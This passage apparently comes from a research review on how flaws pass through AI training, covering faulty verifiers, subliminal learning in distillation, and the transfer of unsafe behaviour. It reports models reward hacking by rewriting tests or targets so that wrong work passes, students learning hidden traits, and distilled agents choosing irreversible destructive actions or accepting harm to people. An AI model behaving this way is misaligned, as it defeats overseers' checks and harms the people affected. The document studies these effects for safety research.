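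Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 short phrases as triggers. The result depended mainly on how often the model used a phrase before training and whether the phrase tended to appear in correct answers. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if it tended to appear in wrong answers, and made accuracy level off too early if it tended to appear in correct ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers mostly died out. The trigger also has to work reliably, as the models did not exploit "python" when it earned the reward only half the time.

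A verifier that makes fewer errors at first can do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, the verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up less accurate, especially Olmo 3. The one-sided reward probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small R1-distilled model to mark mathematics, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. They then used this judge, together with Math-Verify, to train Qwen2.5-7B. After about 450 training iterations the reward jumped, and GPT-4o's marks for Qwen2.5-7B's answers then fell steeply. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to produce meaningless answers that the judge accepted as correct. This did not happen in training with Math-Verify alone or with the original version of the judge, although the original also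 readily accepted bad answers when tested directly. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was not strong enough to exploit the original judge.

Many false positives in real test suites may do little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with incomplete tests. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with these tests than with stricter ones, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, presumably because the wrong programs shared no single trick.

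### The same faulty verifier with different base models

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models from the Qwen and Llama families to write programs that combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could also cheat by editing the problem or the test that checked their solution. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the actual task.

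The researchers next fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then cheated in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak of training. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size fine-tuned on the same examples, almost never cheated. But Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time when cheating made up 5% to 20% of a smaller fine-tuning set.

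Models that exploited the test harness sometimes did so in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed. Both models would submit wrong solutions, but a developer looking for one trick could miss the other.

Egashira and colleagues also found that the same error affected models differently. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese, while Olmo 3 repeated English words until the language detector made a mistake. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the two base models had no effect on it.

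A shared verifier is therefore most likely to cause the same flaw in models that already behave alike, for instance because they share a base model. It could also do so in unrelated models if the trigger is something nearly all of them produce, such as a slightly inaccurate number. The range of models tested is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

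### How one verifier could cause the same flaw in several models

Suppose two developers use the three-step comparison that accepts 10,001 for 10,000. On questions with large answers, their models get the same reward for a near miss as for an exact answer, so training doesn't push either model to be exact. Both could then fail on the same questions, though not necessarily with the same wrong number. Xin did not train any models with this matcher, but Egashira and colleagues happened to train the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with the same tolerance. Its accuracy levelled off at that tolerance and collapsed at every larger one they tried.

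Shared false negatives could also leave different models with the same gaps. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.5% of the rewritten answers that were sets of numbers. If several developers use that setting, their models may all learn less from questions whose answers are sets. The effect would be largest where the verifier rejects every correct answer, since training on those questions would not help.

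Errors in test suites spread most directly through public training data. Any developer who fine-tunes on SWE-smith's released records trains on some of the same wrong patches. Most of these patches are specific to one bug and may teach a model little about others, but a general habit, such as tailoring code to the visible tests, could carry over to other tasks. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, cheating did carry over to ordinary programming problems. Such failures seem uncommon so far among leading models. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by the five top models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and confirmed only 12 as wrong, though these came from four of the five models. The true number may be higher, because the review counted only clear cases.

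Even with a shared judge, each training run has to come across outputs that the judge wrongly accepts before the model can learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs that used the same judge but different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer would notice such a collapse and be unlikely to release the model. Milder flaws, such as accuracy that levels off a little early, are easier to miss and so more likely to reach finished models.

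Developers can limit the damage with a second, better verifier. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth training step, which mostly restored accuracy where it had levelled off. The models usually kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, so if two developers did this, their models might still share the trigger without sharing many errors. Where a false positive caused collapse, the researchers needed the perfect verifier on every second step.

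Nobody appears to have compared models that different developers trained with the same faulty verifier. Egashira et al. and Khalifa et al. each trained all their own models with the same data and settings. The claim that a shared verifier causes correlated failures in separately developed models is therefore an inference from these experiments. The inference is weaker when the developers use different base models or training questions.

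Math-Verify makes different errors under its two settings, so using the same library does not guarantee the same errors. The Qwen team's matcher is a clearer case of reuse, since the SimpleRL researchers adopted it for their own training. Xin recommends publishing a matcher's version and settings, but technical reports rarely give them. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether two models trained with "Math-Verify" had nearly identical verifiers or ones that disagreed on half of the answers.

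## Experiments on hidden preferences passed through training data

Developers can look for and remove visible mistakes in a teacher's text, but the text can also change a student in ways that nobody would notice by reading it. In a study by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026, a language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that does not visibly contain it. If this happens in ordinary distillation, many students of one teacher could share a flaw that no filter on the training text would catch.

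### How the experiment works

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code. It has six steps:

1. The researchers turn a model such as Qwen2.5-7B into a teacher by adding a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. One example begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
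2. The teacher receives short number sequences and continues each with up to ten more numbers between 0 and 999. It writes 30,000 continuations.
3. A filter discards any continuation that contains something other than numbers in the requested format, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these 10,000 continuations. The student never sees the system prompt.
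5. They train a control student in the same way, on numbers that the model wrote without the system prompt.
6. They ask both students for their favorite animal and compare how often each names the teacher's.

The control is necessary because fine-tuning on any numbers can change a model's answers about animals. Only the difference between the two students' answers counts as transfer.

The numbers show no obvious sign of the preference. Qwen writes some numbers, such as 123 and 678, more often than others, but it does so with or without the system prompt. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell sequences written with the prompt from those written without it, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

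Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, also passed animal preferences through other kinds of data, including lists of colors, names and minerals, code, news summaries, and step-by-step reasoning. Students trained on reasoning showed little of the preference when asked for a one-word answer, but more when the question also invited them to reason. An audit could therefore miss an acquired trait if its questions don't resemble the training data, which is a concern for models distilled from reasoning models.

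### Results on open models

The effect was large in Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in Gemma3-4B and nearly absent in Ministral-8B. In the strongest case, Qwen's control student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump did so in about 78%. Preferences for politicians generally passed more strongly than preferences for animals. When the teacher's favorite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen student named it less often than the control did.

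Van der Weijden and colleagues also had teachers write chess moves, which passed on preferences more weakly than numbers did. Limiting the teacher to single digits made the effect stronger, although they had expected the limit to leave less room for a hidden signal.

Qwen's behavior also changed in other ways. The share of its answers that properly named an animal fell from about 99% to about 50%. When asked about politicians, the control refused to answer 20% to 25% of the time and the trained student refused less often, but that difference could explain only a small part of the rise to 78%.

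Nobody knows why Ministral resists the trait, which may still have been present in its training data. *SALVE*, a method described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), searches for a prompt that would account for a dataset. It approximately recovered the teacher's prompt even from datasets that barely changed the student, including those of two Llama models, so data that has no effect on one student may still affect another.

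Students do not always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

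A student model sometimes picks up the topic of its teacher's preference but not whether the teacher loves or hates it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But students named crimson as a color they loved in only 3% of answers when their teacher hated it, compared with 65% when their teacher loved it. A developer who knows a teacher's flaw therefore cannot assume that its students will have the same flaw, or that testing for that flaw alone is enough.

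### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how unrelated data can carry a trait. It applies when a teacher and a student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step, and then the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. The student's step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on.

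*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the core of the argument in terms of J, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Let d be the teacher's small step, which points in the direction that reduces the teacher's own loss (here, its failure to prefer owls). The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by

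Δ = η JᵀJ d,

where η is a positive step size. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so number sequences work as well as stories about owls, provided that the teacher's step changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student's step also lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged, because d points downhill on that loss.

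The argument fails if the starting weights differ. The teacher and student then have different tables, and the product of two different tables can move the student toward the teacher or away from it. The student's outputs also differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify digits without training on any images of digits.

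The theorem covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. The theorem also does not specify how far the student moves, which may be too little to change any answer. In the main experiment, the teacher is the original model with a system prompt, so its weights are identical to the student's and d is zero. Taken literally, the theorem does not apply to this best-known result, although it does apply to teachers that acquire their preference through a small amount of fine-tuning.

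### Whether the teacher and student need the same base model

Developers with different base models often use the same teacher, so the most important question for correlated failure is whether subliminal learning passes between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that it does not. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer even between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures.

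Tang and colleagues used small research models, Pythia and an earlier OLMo, which come in versions that differ in only one or two ways. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted those that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows how common these students were and their median gain over their matched controls.

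| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
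| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. Between Pythia and OLMo, 86% of students failed to do so, which means a typical student gained less than 2.5 points. Transfer between these two architectures is still real, because 774 students beat every control and chance would rarely produce more than 229.

The studies measured different things, which helps reconcile their findings. Blank and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 internally to favor a trait, then measured whether this helped each model predict text written by a model with that trait. The adjustment reliably helped with a model's own text, but it made Olmo 3 worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This suggests that little would pass between the two, but it does not rule out a small effect in a trained student. Tang and colleagues looked for such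 effects directly, mostly in students of 160 million to one billion parameters. They fine-tuned their teachers to hold the preference, tried many training settings, and measured the probability of the animal's name, which can rise by a percentage point or two while the student's answers hardly change. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had been trained long enough to damage its general command of language.

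Results in larger models are similar. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named a cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named one in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, also found much weaker transfer between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families than within each family.

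A skill can pass from teacher to student in the same way, and this transfer also seems to need a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary questions, and a Qwen student trained on the answers got better at counting letters. The student's accuracy was 16.8 points higher than the base model's in one setup and 32.5 points higher in another. A student built on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

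Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes answers that mention or hint at its preference. Students from other families still acquire the preference, but the filter may miss some hints. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one in 200 answers in a published dataset from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. A newer judging model rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. Students trained on a new dataset filtered by this model named Catholicism about half as often, at least in the most restricted form of fine-tuning. Any model that can process English can learn from such hints, so the student does not need to share the teacher's base model,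 and it is debatable whether this counts as subliminal learning.

Preferences can also pass between different models through the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on text the student wrote. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 it passed more strongly than from a teacher made from the student's own base model. The teacher's probabilities can favor animal words even where the text never mentions an animal. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply between a teacher and student made from the same model, and almost vanished from the smaller Pythia model to the larger. Much of the signal was therefore visible in the probabilities, though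 not in the text.

### How the numbers carry a preference

Several explanations concern the data. One is that some words and numbers become entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". But Blank and colleagues note that transfer persists after researchers remove the entangled numbers. Another is that transfer depends on divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. According to Amjith and colleagues, leaving those tokens out of the training loss removes most of the transfer.

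Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone are enough to transfer the bias. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's answers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers lost most of the effect when they shuffled numbers across a teacher's answers in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. The form of the signal apparently depends on the model, so a filter that removes it from one teacher's data may fail on another's.

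Blank and colleagues studied what changes inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of values called activations. The researchers averaged the difference that a system prompt such as "You love cats" makes to these activations. Adding this average, called a steering vector, to the unprompted model's activations makes the model favor cats. Fine-tuning the student on the numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's activations in much the same direction.

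To test whether the vector was responsible, Blank and colleagues had an unprompted model write numbers with the vector added, and its students acquired the preference. When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher as it wrote, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of its preference. The vector thus explains most of the effect but, as they acknowledge, not all of it.

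This account fits the evidence about the data. A steering vector changes which numbers the teacher prefers at certain points, and a student with the same weights can match those choices by acquiring the vector. A student with different weights represents cats differently, so matching the numbers changes it in some other way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the teacher as a random network, whose quirks can be traced to their cause only with an identical network. Neither account predicts the weak transfer between unrelated models that Tang and colleagues found.

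Each example contributes very little to the trait. Liu and colleagues scored each number sequence by how much more probable the biased prompt made it, and these scores barely predicted the effect of one training step (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they grouped the sequences by score and trained for 200 steps, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85. Removing the few most suspicious examples from a dataset is therefore unlikely to remove the trait.

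### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank caps the number of independent directions the correction can have, a limit that full fine-tuning does not impose.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that LoRA causes the effect, because the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. They also concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. If both claims were right, a developer could avoid the problem by paying for full fine-tuning.

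Feng and colleagues showed that the amount of data matters more than the training method. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named the cat in 87% of answers, and a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer, although transferring a preference for dogs took a million. Plain gradient descent, without an adaptive optimizer, produced transfer with 100,000 different examples but not with 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues separately obtained transfer in Pythia by combining full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent.

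Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a student with many adjustable weights can memorize a small dataset, whereas a large dataset forces it to learn what the examples have in common. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values had an effect similar to that of a larger dataset. When a rank-128 student was trained on 10,000 examples, it showed no preference for cats without a penalty but named them in about 80% of answers with one. A developer might well add such a penalty to prevent side effects.

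Feng and colleagues' method also explains some earlier failures. Blank and colleagues had reported that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not transfer in Qwen, and that the corresponding steering vectors had no effect. With rank 1 and a better learning rate, both preferences transferred strongly. But Feng and colleagues generally chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, whereas a developer would choose the one that best fits unseen data. At the rates a developer would choose, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did. A more complex trait, answering in French when a question contained a woman's name, never transferred under full fine-tuning.

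DeepSeek trained its Qwen students on about 800,000 samples, more than it took to pass on a preference for cats through full fine-tuning. A dataset of that size doesn't protect the students from picking up the teacher's hidden preferences, but having a different base model from the teacher probably does.

### A chain of ten students

Developers train models on the output of models that learned from other models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a hidden trait survives in such a chain. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples of text about owls, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the numbers that passed a filter. That copy then wrote numbers to train the next one, and so on for ten generations.

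Averaged over three chains, the share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100% in the first teacher to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% at the tenth. The original Qwen mentioned an owl in none of its 300 answers. After the first step, each generation mentioned owls about a tenth less often than the one before. The first drop was larger probably because the first teacher learned from text about owls and every later model learned only from numbers.

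The researchers chose two of the three chains based on how many of their teachers' answers passed the filter, so the chains are not a random sample. Across eight teachers whose training differed only in the random seed, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so almost no data passed the filter and the trait died out. Each generation started from the same copy of Qwen. A chain that moved between companies would change base models and probably lose the trait much sooner.

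When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth generation of students stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their activations were still shifted in the direction of the teachers that preferred owls. When the researchers added that shift to the original Qwen, again without the system prompt, it mentioned owls in up to 18.9% of answers. Two models tested without the default prompt could therefore both pass a test for some trait, then both show the trait in a product that uses the prompt.

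### STIFLE, a method for finding an unknown trait

To test a student model for a specific preference, such as a love of owls, an auditor has to suspect that preference first. Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE for traits that nobody suspects. It relies on the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, whereas useful skills vary from task to task.

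The method takes several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. It then compares the resulting changes in the weights. If Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary and covary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄.

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly in the skill's direction. The variances are 0.01 and 4, and dividing the averages by them gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

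Egan and colleagues tried this on ten tasks, using nine to find the direction and the tenth to test it. Removing that direction from the tenth student suppressed its preference for the animal without making it worse at the task. Making the same edit five to eight times as large caused the model to mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could use this to identify the trait, although the larger edit also made the model much worse at its task.

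The proof behind the method assumes that the trait passes consistently in every dataset, that the tasks do not require it, and that the datasets differ enough from one another. STIFLE returns some direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested the method only on Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-8 LoRA and the same system prompt for every task. They did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions.

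The second requirement is the hardest to meet in cases of correlated failure, because a reasoning model's bad habit may be part of how it solves equations, whereas an animal preference has nothing to do with solving them. Qwen's habit of writing code and making up its output would vary between mathematics and news summaries much as a skill does, so STIFLE would probably miss it. STIFLE might do better with a bias that affects all of a teacher's work equally, such as a tendency to flatter.

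Amjith and colleagues' weight lens needs only one trained student and the original model. It shows which words the change in weights promotes, and with it they identified the trait of nearly every student they tested. They too used LoRA and implanted the traits deliberately.

### What implanted preferences imply for commercial distillation

The largest effects occurred when the teacher and student had the same starting weights. DeepSeek's R1-distilled models have Qwen and Llama bases, so they do not share R1's starting weights. A developer that trains several specialists and distils them into one model, as the makers of Motif 3 did, comes closer to this condition if all the models start from the same checkpoint. Hidden transfer is therefore more likely to give one company's models a common flaw than to spread a flaw from R1 to several companies' models.

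The experiments also favor transfer in ways that commercial training does not. The usual system prompt tells the teacher to think about one animal constantly and express love for it in every answer, and every training example comes from that teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently. Commercial datasets often mix outputs from several teachers with human text, and in Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiments, adding clean answers weakened the effect.

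Preferences more plausibly pass between companies' models through the ordinary meaning of training data than through hidden numerical patterns. R1's traces are prose, mathematics and code, and a student built on any base model can pick up the habits they contain. Some of these habits may be too subtle for a filter to catch, as the words associated with Catholicism were, but a better filter can catch more of them. Developers who distil from a teacher's probabilities have more reason to worry, because Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between different models this way even when the text contained no trace of them. Any company can compute those probabilities for an open model.

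A shared preference for cats would not make two models fail the same mathematics question. The letter-counting experiment in *Beyond Owls* is more relevant to correlated failure because it changed which questions the student got right. If a skill can pass through unrelated answers, a weakness might too, and some researchers have passed on harmful behavior in this way. But these experiments compared each student with a control, not with another student of the same teacher, so they do not measure how often two students would get the same question wrong.

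## Experiments on unsafe behaviour passed from teacher to student

Distillation might pass on harmful tendencies, such as deleting files or giving dangerous advice, as well as harmless ones, such as a love of owls. Several groups of researchers have tested this by giving a teacher model a harmful tendency and training students on its harmless outputs. In a few other experiments, the teacher already had the tendency.

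### A student that learned to delete

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by archiving a file or closing an account. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, such as dealing with a spam account. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as reading files and writing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "purge" or "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

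The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, against 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% figure is the average of three training runs, whose rates varied widely (59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%). All three rates were significantly higher than the original model's, so the effect is real, but its size is very uncertain.

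Part of the increase comes from the brevity of the teacher's plans and is unrelated to deletion. The original model's plans ran to about 65 words and several tool calls, while the teacher's had around ten words and usually one call. Fine-tuning on such short plans teaches a student to act at once, and sometimes that action is destructive. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. This teacher's student is the format-matched control. They also trained a student of a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks.

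| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-plan test, the deleting teacher's student was 28.6 points above the format-matched control. This is a better estimate of the inherited trait than the student's 34.3-point difference from the original model. The last two columns come from a more realistic test, in which tool calls took effect and the agent had up to eight turns and could look things up before acting. In this test, both controls chose destructive first actions about as rarely as the original model, but the student was still 20.0 points above the format-matched control. It irreversibly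 destroyed something in a third of its episodes. In a separate set of tasks whose prompts forbade destruction, students nearly always complied.

The effect was much smaller on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks with real execution. The implanted flaw was a preference for "chmod 777", a command that gives every user full access to a file, and the researchers replaced this command with a safer setting throughout the training records. The student's first permission change was still "chmod 777" in 2 of the 26 tasks in which it changed permissions (7.7%), while the original model's never was, but Dang and colleagues do not base their claim on these two cases.

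They could not find out how the deletion habit got through the filter. A second model used as an auditor found only one more suspicious plan among 1,200, and students trained without that plan were no safer (41.8%). The filter itself may have let information through. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teachers' plans and almost none of the controls', so the set of remaining tasks could reflect the teacher's habit even if every remaining plan was harmless. But larger Qwen models also passed on the habit, even though the filter kept most of their plans.

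In these results, the teacher and student share a base model. When a Llama teacher instead trained a Qwen2.5-7B student, the student chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. This 9.3-point gap is weak evidence of transfer between base models, because the rate in one of the three runs was only 3.6%, far below the original Qwen's, and there was no format-matched control for Qwen. In Llama, the format alone had added 5.7 points.

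### One teacher with students on three base models

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides a better test of transfer between base models. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when this served its task, and another to avoid such harm. Both copies and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every version answered correctly, and trained students on each version's answers.

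The students were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between pursuing its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. The student of the original teacher is a good control because it learned from correct answers to the same questions, written by a model that differed only in the implanted trait. Teachers built on a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and almost none on Granite. The trait was also fairly narrow, since the students' compliance with harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's.

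Part of the signal is in the divergence tokens between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, which made up about 2% of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". Leaving those positions out of training closed 64% of the gap between the two Granite students and 28% of the gap between the two Qwen students, compared with leaving out random positions. The effect persisted after another model paraphrased all the answers. A developer who inspected this data would have found correct answers to science questions and no reason to remove any of them.

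### When the student writes and the teacher only scores

In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the teacher's score for each token of the student's text is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely. If the student gave a word a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is log 2, or +0.69. If the teacher gives it 10%, the score is −0.69.

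*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others. The teachers were models fine-tuned on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice. The students were copies of the original models, trained on 240 prompts about many other subjects. For the two methods that use the teacher's own text, a judging model first removed harmful answers. The table shows how often each model gave coherent but harmful answers, averaged over many teachers and types of question.

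| Model | Text written by | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 49.8% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Student, hard labels | Teacher | 27.1% | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| Student, soft labels | Teacher | 39.7% | 39.9% | 36.0% |
| Student, on-policy | Student | 38.9% | 41.2% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on about as much harmful behaviour as soft labels and clearly more than hard labels, although the student never saw any text written by the teacher. To test whether the teacher's scores were reinforcing the student's own occasional harmful answers, the researchers removed those answers before every update. This made almost no difference (37.6% with the filter and 36.8% without it for Qwen), so the teacher's scores on harmless text were enough to pass on the behaviour.

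In on-policy and soft-label distillation, the text and the scores can come from different sources, so Askin and colleagues could vary one at a time. The prompts strongly affected how much harmful behaviour passed to the student. When on-policy distillation used mathematics problems instead of the broad prompts, harmful answers from Llama students fell from 67.2% to 24.5% on one set of tests, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The kind of harmful behaviour depended mostly on the teacher. In one soft-label experiment, students of a Qwen teacher corrupted on medical tutoring gave an average of 52.8% harmful answers when trained on that teacher's text, and 51.7% when trained on text from a model corrupted on sports summaries. When the teacher was the model corrupted on sports summaries, the averages were 12.8% and 16.4% with the same two sources of text. Two developers who use the same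 teacher with different prompts might therefore produce models with similar flaws to different degrees.

All of Askin and colleagues' students shared their teacher's base model. Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation between different base models, with their Qwen3-32B teachers scoring text written by Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students. Students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps are significant but much smaller than the gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points after training on the teachers' answers.

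The method is spreading. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, describe it as popular for training language models after pretraining. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies it to coding agents and shows that it works even when the teacher's token vocabulary differs from the student's, so developers with different base models can more easily use the same teacher. The method's spread matters for correlated failure because developers can't take the usual precaution of filtering the teacher's text when the teacher writes none. They would have to test the teacher instead.

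Even a test of the teacher's own answers could miss a flaw in its scoring. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two uncorrupted teachers. One gave better scores to correct and shorter answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. The other, Qwen3-4B, gave better scores to overlong, repetitive answers, and its student collapsed into writing them instead of learning to reason like its teacher.

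### Which mistakes on-policy distillation passes on

On-policy distillation passes on some mistakes more slowly than others. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, a mistake their students almost never made before distillation. After 42 training steps, the usual form of on-policy distillation had raised the students' error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. A variant that trains the student towards the teacher's own choice at each point in the student's text raised it by 13 to 23 percentage points.

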